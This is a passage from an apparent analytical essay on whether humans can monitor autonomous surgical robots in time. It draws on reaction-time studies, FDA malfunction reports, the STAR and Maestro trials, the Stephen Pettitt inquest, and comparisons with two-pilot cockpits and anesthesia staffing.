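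Researchers have rarely timed these steps for robots that act by themselves. Nagy and Haidegger (2022), in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, note that studies of surgical automation seldom test how control passes back to the surgeon. The closest surgical measurements come from emergencies with teleoperated robots. Hübler, Hensel and colleagues (2026), in *Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery*, had six hospital teams respond to a simulated cardiac arrest during a robotic operation. The teams had to detach the robot (surgeons call this undocking) so that someone could press on the patient's chest. Each team did this three times, with the third unannounced and three to five months after the second.

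| What the time covers | Condition | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the emergency to start of undocking | First attempt | 18.5 seconds |
| Start of the emergency to start of undocking | Third attempt | 7.2 seconds |
| Undocking | da Vinci, all attempts | 20.8 seconds |
| Undocking | Hugo, a rival robot, all attempts | 41.0 seconds |
| Start of the emergency to chest compressions | First attempt | 58.2 seconds |
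| Start of the emergency to chest compressions | Third attempt | 31.8 seconds |

These times would probably be longer with real patients. The same staff had taken 4.0 minutes to undock the da Vinci and 5.6 minutes to undock the Hugo after ordinary operations, though they had no reason to hurry then. A cardiac arrest is also easier to recognize than most robot errors, because it appears on a monitor and can mean only one thing.

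A surgeon doesn't need to undock the robot to stop a robot assistant from pulling. The best figures on such quick takeovers come from partly automated cars. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review, found that drivers took 2.72 seconds on average to take back control, with averages in individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they were busy with another demanding task, as a dissecting surgeon would be.

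A surgeon could react faster than a driver, because pressing a stop pedal is simpler than steering out of danger. But *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* measures time from when the car asks the driver to take over. A surgeon whose robot gives no warning has to notice the error first, and the driving figures do not include that time.

The time needed to understand the error depends on what the surgeon was doing beforehand. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) found that drivers who were more aware of the situation reacted sooner to a takeover request, for example by looking back at the road, but awareness explained less about how long the takeover itself lasted. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents*, which is about software, not robots, distinguishes a "warm" takeover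 by someone who has been involved from a "cold" one by someone who has not. A surgeon watching a bone mill would take over warm, while one who has spent ten minutes dissecting elsewhere in the picture starts colder and may have to work out which clips the robot has already placed.

### How far the tool travels

The distance a tool travels during an error is its speed multiplied by the time from the start of the error until the tool stops. A tool moving at 5 mm per second for 1.5 seconds travels 7.5 mm.

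Whether 7.5 mm is too far depends on what lies nearby, which varies between patients. One comparison is the 3 mm tolerance that engineers set for tissue movement in tests of a keyhole version of STAR, the robot that sews bowel (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2022, *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis*). If the tissue had moved farther than that since the robot planned its stitches, the software advised a new plan, because the shift would use up more than half of the tool's jaw and misplace the stitch. The table applies this tolerance to three delays.

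| Total delay | Where the delay comes from | Distance at 5 mm per second | Highest speed that stays within 3 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 seconds | Fastest average in the driving studies | 3.5 mm | 4.3 mm per second |
| 1.5 seconds | Assumed for the example | 7.5 mm | 2.0 mm per second |
| 2.72 seconds | Overall average in the driving studies | 13.6 mm | 1.1 mm per second |

At 5 mm per second, even the fastest reaction is slightly too slow. A looser margin helps only a little. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* describes an experiment in which a robot pulled on model tissue during cutting, and most cuts stayed within boundaries of 5 mm on either side. Slowing the robot down shortens the distance it travels before the surgeon reacts, but makes the operation longer.

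Some errors are complete before anyone can react. STAR's tool drives its needle through the tissue in 0.5 seconds, less than the fastest average reaction time in the driving studies, so the surgeon can prevent a bad stitch only by judging the needle's position before it fires. The same is presumably true of a clip that snaps shut or a short burst of cutting current. Errors that build up slowly, such as excessive pulling or a bone mill drifting off its path, leave time to limit the damage.

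An error that nobody can stop may still be reversible. *When seconds matter* (Büdeyri, Ramspott and colleagues, 2026) separates recoverable errors, such as minor bleeding, from non-recoverable ones, such as injury to a major vessel. A surgeon can redo a bad stitch. In SRT-H's sequence, the robot performs five more tasks between placing the first clip on a tube and cutting the tube. If the first clip is on the wrong duct, the surgeon has until the cut to notice and may be able to remove the clip. After the cut, the only remedy is a repair. A surgeon who can check the robot only once should therefore do so just before the cut.

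### After the robot stops

Stopping a robot can itself injure the patient. If the robot is pressing on a bleeding vessel, removing its arm restarts the bleeding, and if it is gripping tissue, pulling it away may tear the tissue.

Ryan, Shakir and Francis (2026), in *Emergency undocking in robotic surgery*, asked 52 people who work with surgical robots, mostly surgeons and their assistants, to agree on what a team should do. The surgeon should announce the emergency and say which arms to detach. If there is time, the surgeon should stop operating, and the team should straighten the instruments, release them from the tissue and remove them before detaching the arms. All 40 panelists who voted on the question agreed that an arm controlling bleeding must stay in place until the bleeding is controlled another way. If the bleeding is out of control, the team should remove everything at once, and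 a suitably trained bedside assistant may open the abdomen and pack it before the surgeon has scrubbed in.

The panel agreed on each step separately, and the researchers then put the steps in order. Only 28 of the 52 panelists worked in units with a formal protocol for this. With robot assistants, the surgeon might want to stop one instrument while continuing to use the others, a problem the protocol was not written for.

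Surgeons can also make the wrong decision after the robot has stopped. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) describes an operation in which a component failed and the robot reported an error it could not recover from. The surgeon chose to work the camera by hand instead of abandoning the robot. The operation became very long, the gas that held the body cavity open escaped, and the patient was injured. Alemzadeh and colleagues suggest that poor training, poor troubleshooting and the decision to continue all contributed.

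### Taking over in the hardest cases

Surgeons call the change from a robotic operation to a manual one "conversion". It is uncommon, occurring in about 1% of robotic operations according to Ryan and colleagues, though the rate depends on the type of surgery. *Comparing the Oncologic and Surgical Outcomes of Laparoscopic Versus Robotic Rectal Cancer* reports two trials in which surgeons converted 8.1% and 1.7% of robotic rectal operations to open surgery, compared with 12.2% and 3.9% of ordinary keyhole operations.

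Low conversion rates are good for patients but give surgeons little practice. At a rate of 1%, a surgeon who performs 100 robotic operations a year converts once a year. Of the 52 people on Ryan and colleagues' panel, 17 had never experienced an emergency undocking.

The few operations that surgeons convert also tend to be difficult ones. In *Transitioning to da Vinci Xi for colorectal cancer surgery*, surgeons converted three of 102 bowel operations, two because of bleeding and one because dense scar tissue had stuck the organs together. One of the patients who bled had advanced cancer and Crohn's disease. *Robotic versus laparoscopic rectal cancer surgery during institutional transition* notes that patients do worse after conversion. The difficulty that forced the conversion may explain much of this, so the worse outcomes do not prove that surgeons convert badly.

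Autonomous robots would make the skill problem worse. A da Vinci surgeon makes every surgical decision at the console, and so has been operating right up to the switch to open surgery. A surgeon whose robot usually does the clipping and dissection would lose practice in those too. Nagy and Haidegger warn that this loss of skill could endanger patients when the robot fails, especially if failures are rare. As Bainbridge argued about industrial plants, operators who take over need more skill than usual, because something has already gone wrong.

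Practice on simulators solves part of the problem. *Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery* describes a hospital where 20 rehearsals of emergency conversion cut the time it took by 55%. Büdeyri and colleagues report that drills at another hospital reduced the time for emergency undocking from 3 minutes to 40 seconds. These drills teach a team who does what and in which order, but they don't teach a surgeon to stop bleeding deep in a scarred abdomen. Khanna, Raison and colleagues (2025), in *At the cutting edge*, call for training in takeover and for measures against the loss of skill. Surgeons could, for example, perform some operations without the robot, although those patients would miss any benefit it brings.

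### What malfunction reports show

Alemzadeh and colleagues analyzed the reports about surgical robots that the FDA received from 2000 to 2013, when US surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic operations. The 10,624 reports included 8,061 malfunctions, 1,391 injuries and 144 deaths. Surgeons switched to a non-robotic technique in 7.3% of the reported cases. System errors and lost or blurred video accounted for 59% of these switches.

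When the robot's safety mechanism detects a fault, it triggers a system error, so the surgeon knows something is wrong. Lost video is just as obvious. With faults like these, the surgeon has little to detect and mainly has to work out how to continue.

A robot that moves when it should not is harder to deal with. Alemzadeh and colleagues counted 1,078 reports of unintended operation, including 52 injuries and two deaths. This category also includes instruments that failed to work or that the robot did not recognize, so fewer than 1,078 reports involved uncommanded movement.

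Many malfunctions are never reported to the FDA. The reports it receives suggest a malfunction in about 0.5% of operations, but hospitals that published their own figures found an average of 3%. In 0.9% of operations, surgeons switched to another surgical technique because of a failure.

These data are old, but a more recent review, *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, still calls them the most comprehensive available. *Research on adverse event classification algorithm of da Vinci surgical robot* uses 4,568 FDA reports from 2013 to 2023, of which 2,084 involved harm to a patient. Alemzadeh and colleagues counted more than 5,000 reports in 2013 alone, so the newer collection must be a selection and cannot show a trend.

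Studies of other robots give similar figures. In *Exploring robotic total hysterectomies*, the Senhance robot malfunctioned in 3.4% of 295 operations, mostly in the console, monitor or camera. In *Robotic-Assisted Spinal Instrumentation from C1 to S1*, a spine robot malfunctioned in one of 48 operations, and surgeons abandoned it or converted in two of 39. In *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) found 546 adverse events in FDA reports on robotic hip replacement from 2017 to 2021, and 56% were hardware failures during the operation.

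Almost all of this evidence concerns machines that malfunctioned. But a robot could mistake the common bile duct for the cystic duct and clip it without malfunctioning or raising an error code. These data therefore provide little information about the errors that matter most for a robot assistant.

### Switches and boundaries

If people cannot react in time, designers can try to reduce what the surgeon must monitor. One method is a hold-to-run control, a pedal or button that the surgeon must keep pressed for the robot to move. Some industrial robots have a three-position version, which stops the machine if the operator lets go or squeezes harder in alarm.

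A hold-to-run control lets the surgeon stop the robot faster, because letting go takes less time than finding a stop button. It also stops the robot if the surgeon walks away. But the surgeon still has to notice the error, and can easily keep a foot on the pedal while looking at something else. During a long bone cut, the surgeon may keep pressing the pedal out of habit, even when not paying attention. Surgeons at a console also use pedals for other tasks, so adding another could lead to mistakes. If a needle fires in half a second, the surgeon can't let go in time to stop it.

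Boundaries work better against fast errors because they do not depend on anyone reacting. The AquaBeam cannot cut outside the angle, depth and outline the surgeon set beforehand, according to Khanna and colleagues. The surgeon does the most demanding checking before the cut starts, when he or she has no other task to attend to.

The surgeon still has to notice whether the boundary is in the right place. If the surgeon drew it wrongly, the robot will cut the wrong tissue while staying inside it. The boundary can also become wrong during the operation. A bone-milling robot matches its plan to the patient's bone at the start, and if the leg then shifts, the permitted area no longer lines up with the bone. The spine robot in the British study had no inaccurate matches and no drift in 48 operations, but with so few operations, the true rate of either could still be as high as about 6%.

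Soft tissue is a harder problem because it keeps moving, so software has to move the boundary with it. In a commentary listed with *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026), Russell Taylor of Johns Hopkins University argues for using models of the individual patient to keep robots within protective limits. A limit around the common bile duct would prevent the mistake in the gallbladder example if the software identified the duct correctly, but software that confused the two ducts would protect the wrong one.

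### Approving each step

Another way to deal with errors that are too fast to stop is to require a person's approval before the robot acts. STAR's software, for example, proposes two plans for the stitches, and a human operator chooses one. The robot then moves to each position, drives the needle through, waits for an assistant to clear the loose thread, and tightens the stitch. If a stitch misses, the operator adjusts the robot's position and repeats it. In live pigs, Saeidi and colleagues also required the operator to approve the firing of the needle as a safeguard.

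| | STAR on model bowel | STAR in live pigs | Surgeon by hand in a live pig |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Stitches | 118 | 86 | 21 |
| Stitches right at the first attempt | 83% | 66% | 57% |
| Average correction | 3.1 mm | 3.85 mm | Not measured |
| Average time | 55 minutes | 62 minutes | 26 minutes |

The robot needed human correction for 29 of the 86 stitches in pigs, or about one in three. The surgeon repositioned the needle for a larger share, nine of 21 stitches, but the comparison is weak because it rests on one pig. The surgeon noticed and corrected those errors while sewing, whereas STAR depended on someone else to notice its errors. The largest correction in the pigs was 8.15 mm, well above the 3 mm tolerance.

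About half of the corrections came at the corners of the bowel, where the tool has trouble reaching. An operator who knew this could watch the corners more closely but would still have to watch the straight sections, where the other half occurred.

Oversight also took a lot of time. In the pigs, planning averaged 8.5 minutes and supervision another 10.2, together nearly three-quarters of the time the surgeon needed to do the whole job by hand. Saeidi and colleagues expect better sensors and fewer corrections to make the robot faster. STAR has already improved, and it now needs less from its operator. An earlier version required the operator to monitor every small step and got only 58% of stitches right without adjustment.

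Approval protects the patient only if the operator can see what is wrong. STAR's operator watched a two-dimensional image, which the researchers considered good enough for supervision. Such an image could make it hard to tell whether both layers of bowel are inside the suturing tool's jaw. The researchers plan to add a sensor that checks this before the needle fires, which would remove one monitoring task.

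### Alerts and software checks

A robot could interrupt the surgeon less often by signaling for help only when its software detects a problem or high uncertainty. STAR signals for help when the tissue has moved more than 3 mm. Its software compares images taken between stitches, so if the tissue moves after an image is taken, the robot may place the next stitch before the software detects the movement.

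An alert may also come too late. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two cars that warned their drivers only about half a second before leaving the lane, but drivers need several times as long to take over. A surgical robot's warning would be equally useless if it came as the needle began to move, and might raise the question of whether the robot's design was defective.

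Alarms can make a takeover harder. In six of nine simulated emergencies with the Hugo robot, undocking set off audible warnings, which added noise while the team tried to communicate. The alarms gave the team no useful information, though Hübler and colleagues saw no effect on the resuscitation.

A robot can also respond to uncertainty by slowing down, as one experimental assistant in *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* does. At half the speed, the tool travels half as far before the surgeon stops it. Wang and colleagues propose showing the surgeon a detailed explanation only when confidence is low or the surgeon asks for one, so that there is less to read during routine work. These designs all fail if the software is confident but wrong, because the robot would then clip the wrong duct at full speed without an alert.

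Separate software that checks each action can catch some of these errors. STAR predicts whether its tool will collide with the tissue and warns the operator if a stitch looks likely to go wrong. It also times its movements to the pauses in the patient's breathing. The program that detects these pauses was right in 90% of samples from live pigs, so it is useful but far from reliable enough to replace a human.

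A check also adds less safety than its accuracy suggests if it relies on the same information as the robot. Suppose a robot places one clip in 100 wrongly and a second program catches 90% of the wrong clips. If the two programs fail independently, one clip in every 1,000 placed will be wrong and go undetected. If both identify the ducts from the same camera picture, blood on the lens can cause both to fail, and more wrong clips get through. A sensor that measures something else, such as whether tissue is in the jaw, avoids this problem.

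### Whether approvals and alerts bring the problem back

Every approval or alert diverts the surgeon's attention. In the pigs, STAR placed a stitch about every three minutes. If a robot needed approval that often while the surgeon was dissecting near an artery, the surgeon would have to stop dissecting each time or approve without looking properly.

Approval works best when the robot is often wrong. An operator who corrects every third stitch has good reason to look carefully each time, but such a robot saves little work. If the robot is wrong only once in 1,000 stitches, the operator is again more likely to miss an error, both because errors are rare and because of complacency.

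Alerts reduce interruptions, but most alerts may be false. If a robot makes one error in 1,000 steps, and its software flags 90% of errors but also 5% of correct steps, the surgeon would receive about 51 alerts per 1,000 steps, of which roughly one would be real. These rates are invented, but any check for rare errors will produce mostly false alarms unless it almost never flags a correct step. In a 17-step gallbladder operation, the surgeon would get slightly less than one alert on average. That is much less disruptive than 17 approvals, but after 50 false alarms a surgeon could easily dismiss the real one.

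Designers can do better by having the robot ask for approval only before steps that are both fast and hard to undo. In SRT-H's part of the operation, the robot could stop before each of the two cuts and show the surgeon which tube is between the blades. These pauses would add little time. A robot that holds tissue has no such moment to stop and ask. Limiting how hard it can pull would help, but the surgeon would still have to notice if the tissue was weaker than expected.

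## Whether a monitoring assistant defeats the purpose of the robot

According to premise 5, paying someone else to watch the robot defeats the purpose of having it. The argument is that hospitals buy the robot to save skilled labor, but a monitoring assistant is useful only if they are about as skilled as the person the robot replaced. The hospital would then still be paying for one skilled person, as well as for the robot.

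The argument that a monitoring assistant defeats the robot's purpose works only if that purpose is mainly to save labor and a good monitor costs about as much as the person replaced. It also includes the assumption that the monitor would catch the errors. If the monitor missed them, the hospital would lose the savings and gain nothing.

### What hospitals buy robots for

Most surgical robots don't save labor. A robot costs up to $2.5 million to buy and $150,000 to $200,000 a year to maintain, according to *Robotic Surgery* (AMA Journal of Ethics, 2023). Its instruments also usually make each operation more expensive than ordinary keyhole surgery. In return, the hospital gets a three-dimensional view, instruments that bend like a wrist, steadier movements and a surgeon who can sit comfortably. Researchers have found few definite benefits for patients over keyhole surgery, so the robot may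 be a poor purchase. But paying a monitoring assistant would not cancel whatever benefits it has.

The argument is even weaker for a bone-milling robot. Hospitals buy it to cut accurately, and it cuts just as accurately with someone watching. The surgeon already stands beside it with idle hands, so the hospital doesn't need to hire a monitor. Monitoring would cancel a labor saving only if the hospital had planned to let the surgeon leave during the milling.

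Some robots make the work less tiring for the assistant but not for the surgeon. *Ergonomics in handheld and robot-assisted camera control* reports a randomized trial of AutoLap, a robotic arm that holds the camera in keyhole surgery. The assistant's posture improved greatly because the assistant no longer had to stand twisted with one hand perfectly still, but the surgeon's posture did not change. A hospital that replaces the assistant with this robot therefore loses the main ergonomic benefit. Keeping the assistant preserves that benefit and leaves somebody available to monitor the robot.

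A hospital may also be short of a particular kind of staff, such as surgeons. If a robot replaces an assisting surgeon but needs a nurse to watch it, the surgeon is free to treat other patients, even if the nurse and the robot together cost as much as the surgeon did.

### Camera holders

Premise 5 fits robotic camera holders best, because companies sell them partly as substitutes for a person. In keyhole surgery, the surgeon's hands are full, so someone else has to hold the camera. *Robotic Endoscope Control Via Autonomous Instrument Tracking* notes that this is typically another surgeon, whose training would be better used elsewhere. Stryker's product page for the joystick-controlled *SoloAssist II robotic scope holder* lists "reduced surgeon participation" and cost savings among its potential advantages.

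Whether a robotic camera holder saves money depends on who held the camera before. When researchers costed one for a single surgeon's keyhole liver operations in 2014 and 2015, the only cheaper assistants were nurses without advanced training and junior doctors in their second postgraduate year. A hospital that had used a senior doctor would save money, and might keep some of the saving if a nurse could do the monitoring. But if it had used a nurse without advanced training, it would save nothing, even before paying for a monitor.

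Some of the assistant's work also passes to the surgeon. In a randomized comparison with human assistants, the voice-controlled AESOP lengthened both preparation and surgery, and its camera needed more commands and manual corrections. Bucher, Bruewer and colleagues, in *Comparison of a surgeon-controlled robotic camera holder with conventional assistants*, point out that surgeons have to steer most camera holders themselves, which adds to their workload. They also note that more and more hospitals are cutting surgical staff at night and on weekends, and might start using camera holders to let surgeons operate alone. A surgeon operating alone would have nobody else to monitor the robot.

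On the other hand, surgeons may like controlling the camera themselves. Kommu and Rané, in *Camera Holding Robotic Devices in Urology*, describe surgeons who constantly have to tell an assistant where to point it. A surgeon who buys a robotic camera holder to avoid this would still control the camera if a nurse monitored the robot.

Newer systems do more by themselves. Moon Surgical's Maestro has two arms on a cart beside the patient. One holds the camera and can follow the surgeon's instruments automatically. The other holds tissue out of the way while the surgeon dissects by hand. Surgical Robotics Technology's *Moon Surgical Announces Successful Completion of First in Human Clinical Study* reports that surgeons in Maestro's first trial did not need an assistant to hold instruments. Another article from the same publication promotes Maestro as a way to reduce staff in the operating room.

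The published studies give less support to the claim about staff. In *Feasibility and Safety Study of the Use of a New Robot (Maestro™)*, a senior and a junior surgeon performed every operation together. This was an early trial, so the second surgeon may have been a precaution. But Azagury, Leclerc and colleagues (2026), in *Laparoscopic Roux-en-Y Gastric Bypass with the Maestro™ System*, also describe the robot as freeing the assistant for other critical tasks during stomach bypass surgery, which means the assistant was still there. Much the same group studied gallbladder removal, in *Integration of a collaborative robotic platform in laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (2026). Both studies measured the time from the first cut to the last stitch:

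| Operation | Patients per group | Average time with Maestro | Average time without | Standard deviation with Maestro | Standard deviation without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallbladder removal | 79 | 29.0 minutes | 29.0 minutes | 10.1 minutes | 15.5 minutes |
| Stomach bypass | 54 | 62.9 minutes | 75.9 minutes | 18.0 minutes | 26.0 minutes |

If these results hold up, Maestro makes bypass operations shorter and the length of both operations more predictable, which helps a hospital schedule them. Both studies took place at a single French hospital, with two surgeons and no randomization. The gallbladder study compared operations using the robot with earlier ones, so other changes at the hospital could explain part of the difference. The times also leave out setup, which averaged 6.1 minutes in a trial of 45 operations that *Emerging robotic platforms in gynecologic surgery* describes.

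This weakens premise 5. If the assistant stays in the room anyway, the hospital pays the same wage whether or not the assistant watches the robot, and the only loss is whatever else the assistant would have done. Maestro's benefits would remain, because they come from a steady camera and steady retraction.

### How skilled the monitor must be

Recognizing a mistake often takes less skill than doing the task. Lu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Is high-quality robotic surgery a solo performance by the console surgeon?*, describe the skills needed to clip a blood vessel safely. The person placing the clip must confirm that the vessel is free of surrounding tissue, judge the angle of the clip and the length of the stump, and make sure nothing else is caught. They must also steer the clip applier past the camera and the robot's arms without blocking the surgeon's view. A monitor needs the same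 judgment but not the same manual skill. The monitor also doesn't have to finish the operation after stopping the robot, because the surgeon is already there.

For some robots, though, the monitor needs more skill than the person the robot replaced. A junior doctor can hold a camera steady without being able to tell the cystic duct from the common bile duct, because the surgeon decides where to clip. If a robot both holds the camera and places clips, its monitor has to know the anatomy well enough to recognize when a clip is about to go in the wrong place. The skill required depends on which of the robot's errors could hurt the patient, but Premise 5 treats it as fixed.

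The person replaced may not be a doctor. Gosavi, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Bedside assistant models in robotic abdominal and pelvic surgery*, compared doctors with other staff as assistants in robotic operations. They found only three studies, all from the United States and none randomized. In rectal operations, the median time was 213 minutes with a dedicated physician assistant (a clinician who is not a doctor) and 255 minutes without one. In gynecologic cancer surgery, employed assistants were associated with 19 fewer minutes at the console and slightly less blood loss than doctors.

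The third study covered transplant, liver and pancreas surgery at a hospital that set up a dedicated robotic team. The share of operations with a trained first assistant rose from 17% to 95%. When surgeons in advanced training were present, the share of cases in which they were the main operator rose from 19% to 94%. The dedicated team may have freed skilled people to operate, although other changes in the program could also explain the rise.

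None of the three studies found an obvious loss of safety, but they were too small to detect a difference in rare injuries. Gosavi and colleagues cannot tell whether the better times came from the assistants' qualifications or from their doing the same job every day. If practice explains the better times, a hospital could train nurses or physician assistants as monitors for less than a surgeon's wage. However, these assistants were helping with teleoperated robots, so the studies did not test whether they could judge a robot's decisions.

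A more skilled monitor probably does help. In *Towards Human-Robotic Collaboration*, Cypko, Timmermann and colleagues (2022) observed robotic operations in which senior surgeons served as bedside assistants. They had lively medical discussions with the operating surgeon and solved problems on their own initiative. A monitor like this might question the robot's plan before it caused an injury that a less experienced monitor might notice only afterwards. The hospital has to decide how much that difference is worth, and this is more useful to ask than whether the monitor is as skilled as the person replaced.

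### The assistant already at the bedside

*Design of Automatic Tool Replacement Mechanism for Laparoscopic Surgical Robot Arm* notes that robotic surgery already needs at least one assistant at the patient's side, so a hospital could ask this person to monitor the robot. The assistant is the obvious person to notice if an arm outside the patient is about to hit another arm or press on the patient.

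The assistant is less well placed to notice errors inside the patient. Lu and colleagues explain that the surgeon at the console sees a magnified three-dimensional picture, while the assistant usually works from a flat monitor and has to infer depth from how tissue and instruments overlap and move. A flat picture may show which duct a clip is on, but makes it harder to see how deep the clip goes or whether its far end has caught something behind the duct. A three-dimensional screen for the assistant might solve this. Lu and colleagues cite an experiment in which such a screen shortened the time assistants needed for complex tasks.

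Attention is a harder problem, because the assistant is already busy exchanging instruments, suctioning blood, holding tissue aside and sometimes firing staplers. In many operations for stomach cancer, the assistant also places the clips on blood vessels. Suction alone takes concentration, because a tip that goes too deep can pull in tissue or drag on a vessel. Premise 3 therefore applies to the assistant as well as the surgeon. When bleeding starts, both will be looking at the blood and may not be watching the robot.

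If a robot held the tissue and did the suction, the human assistant would have time to watch it, and the hospital would not have to hire anyone else to do so. But as the robot did more, the assistant would have less to do except watch, and a dedicated monitor is still subject to the vigilance decrement and tends to miss rare errors.

Hospitals can organize the monitor's job to limit the loss of vigilance. Gallbladder removal took 29 minutes on average in the Maestro study, so a monitor who watched one operation and then did something else might lose little vigilance. In longer operations, two people could take turns. The monitor could also watch closely only while the robot was clipping, cutting or pulling, and help with other work in between.

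Adding a monitor may also make the surgeon less careful. Suppose that a surgeon alone would catch half of the robot's errors, and that a monitor would catch half of those the surgeon missed. Together they should catch 75%. But if the surgeon relaxes because someone else is watching and now catches only 30%, the two together catch 65%. The monitor then prevents 30% of the errors that would otherwise have got through, instead of 50%. (All these figures are invented.)

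The monitoring assistant must also be able to stop the robot. If they can only call out to the surgeon, the robot keeps moving while the surgeon hears the warning, understands it and reaches the control. At 5 mm per second, a two-second delay would let the robot move another 10 mm. Giving the assistant a stop button would avoid this delay, although they might sometimes stop the robot at a bad moment, such as when it is holding a bleeding vessel closed. The surgeon and the assistant would need to agree beforehand which errors justify stopping it without asking.

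### The proposal to make scrub nurses supervisors

In May 2026, surgeons and researchers from King's College London proposed a division of this work in *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics*. They expect scrub nurses, who prepare and hand over instruments, to supervise robots that assist in the operation. Circulating nurses, who fetch supplies, would coordinate robots that do the fetching. Surgeons would remain in charge of the procedure and be responsible for supervision, coordination and high-level decisions.

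Having the scrub nurse monitor the robot would answer premise 5 if it worked, because the nurse is already in the room and on the payroll. It seems most likely to work for a robot that passes instruments, since a scrub nurse knows which one the surgeon needs next and can see a wrong one before it reaches the patient. It seems less likely to work for a robot that clips ducts, unless the nurse has had considerable training in anatomy. The nurse also has to prepare and count instruments, and someone else would have to do that while the nurse watches the robot.

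*AI-embodied surgical robots can revolutionize surgery*, an announcement of the proposal, says the researchers expect clinical data scientists and engineers to join surgical teams, and nurses to gain new skills. If so, labor costs might rise, and hospitals would have to justify the robots by better results for patients. The nurse and the surgeon would both have some duty to supervise the robot, so a hospital would need to decide which of them watches it at any given moment.

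### The experts who left Stephen Pettitt's operation

In 2015 the Freeman Hospital in Newcastle, England, relied on people to watch a robotic operation without making sure that they did. The patient, 69-year-old Stephen Pettitt, had a da Vinci operation to repair a heart valve and died days later. BBC News' *Newcastle robot surgery inquest* reports that he was the first patient in the UK to have this treatment. It was also the surgeon's first robotic repair of this valve, according to *Robotic surgery and the coroner*, an article by the law firm Penningtons.

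The surgeon had arranged for proctors, experts who observe a new procedure and intervene if it seems to be going wrong. A clinical director told the inquest that he had approved the operation "slightly hesitantly", knowing the proctors would be there. BBC News' *Robot surgery experts 'left theatre before end of heart operation'* reports that they left partway through, and that a robotics coordinator testified that no staff knew they were going.

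Penningtons says the operation involved misaligned stitches, trouble positioning the ring that supports the valve, and heavy bleeding. The team had no plan for switching to conventional surgery, and the delay injured the patient further. The inquest heard that the proctors could not have intervened even if they had stayed, because they were not registered with the General Medical Council, which licenses doctors in the UK.

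The coroner, Karen Dilks, concluded that Pettitt died from complications of the operation and partly because it was done with a robot. She said the hospital trust should have a policy on proctors, and sent the Royal College of Surgeons a report dated January 25, 2019 (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *Stephen Pettitt*, 2019). The College published guidance on surgical innovation the same year.

The proctors were there to watch the surgeon's work, not an autonomous robot. It is also unclear whether they would have saved Pettitt, since the inquest heard that the surgeon had had no one-to-one training on the robot. But the case exposes a weakness in any plan that relies on a monitor. The approval depended on people who could leave unnoticed and had no authority to step in. With an autonomous robot, engineers could prevent an unnoticed departure by giving the monitor a hold-to-run control, but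 the hospital would have to give the monitor advance authority to stop the robot.

### Two pilots

Airlines pay two pilots even though an autopilot flies most of the route. One pilot controls the flight path while the other monitors, and they can swap roles. If premise 5 held for airliners, the second pilot would defeat the purpose of the autopilot. Airlines evidently think the autopilot is worth having anyway, partly because it gives the pilots more time to plan and check.

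Aircraft manufacturers have proposed reducing the number of pilots on long flights by letting one pilot rest while the other flies alone at cruising altitude. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concluded in 2025 that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently show this to be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. Its reasons included the loss of cross-checks, fatigue, grogginess after waking, undetected illness and the need for toilet breaks.

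The research behind this conclusion includes a simulator experiment in which a pilot flying alone made a mistake in choosing an airport to divert to, and corrected it only after the second pilot came back and they worked through the decision together (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025, *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*). A monitoring assistant would be hired to catch errors like this one. This is a single incident, but it illustrates why checking one's own decision is weaker than having a colleague check it.

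Rutten and colleagues also considered a cheaper monitor, a member of the cabin crew who would look in every 15 minutes to check that the pilot was well. They thought this would work if the pilot had collapsed, but were less certain that it would reveal subtler problems such as incoherent behavior, and they doubted that asking the same questions each time would remain effective. In a simulation, fellow pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was incapacitated. Like the crew member, a nurse who glanced at a surgical robot now and then might notice that it had stopped or hit something, but not that it was dissecting in the wrong layer.

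The case for paying for a second person of equal skill is weaker in surgery than in aviation. An airline spreads the second pilot's wage over perhaps hundreds of passengers, while a hospital spends the monitoring assistant's wage on one patient. The airline also needs an equally qualified second pilot because that pilot must be able to land the aircraft alone if the first falls ill, whereas a monitoring assistant only has to stop the robot.

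### One monitor for several robots

Hospitals could reduce the cost by having one person watch several robots from a control room. The monitor could be a specialist who did nothing else and took regular breaks. Hospitals in the United States already do something similar in anesthesia, where one anesthesiologist often supervises several operating rooms at once, with a nurse anesthetist or a doctor in training in each.

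*Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* (Burns et al., 2022) analyzed the records of 578,815 adults who had major surgery, other than heart surgery, at 23 US hospitals between 2010 and 2017. After adjustment for risk, 5.06% of patients died or had a serious complication when the anesthesiologist was covering one or two operations at a time, compared with 5.75% when the anesthesiologist was covering three or four. This is a relative increase of 14%, or about one more patient in every 145.

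Burns and colleagues did not assign patients at random. Anesthesiologists may cover more rooms on days when the whole hospital is busy, and other staff shortages could account for some of the harm. One of the researchers, Sachin Kheterpal, said in Michigan Medicine's *Surgery Risks Go Up Depending Upon Anesthesiologists Workload* that the findings needed replication, but suggested that high-risk patients might want to ask how their anesthesia team works.

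Research on surgeons who run overlapping operations also suggests that the patient's risk matters. *Association of Overlapping Surgery With Perioperative Outcomes* (2019) found no significant overall difference in deaths or complications, though overlapping operations took longer. But among high-risk patients, 5.8% died when operations overlapped and 4.7% when they did not. A hospital might therefore share one monitoring assistant among several routine gallbladder operations, but assign a dedicated assistant to a patient with severe scarring or unusual anatomy.

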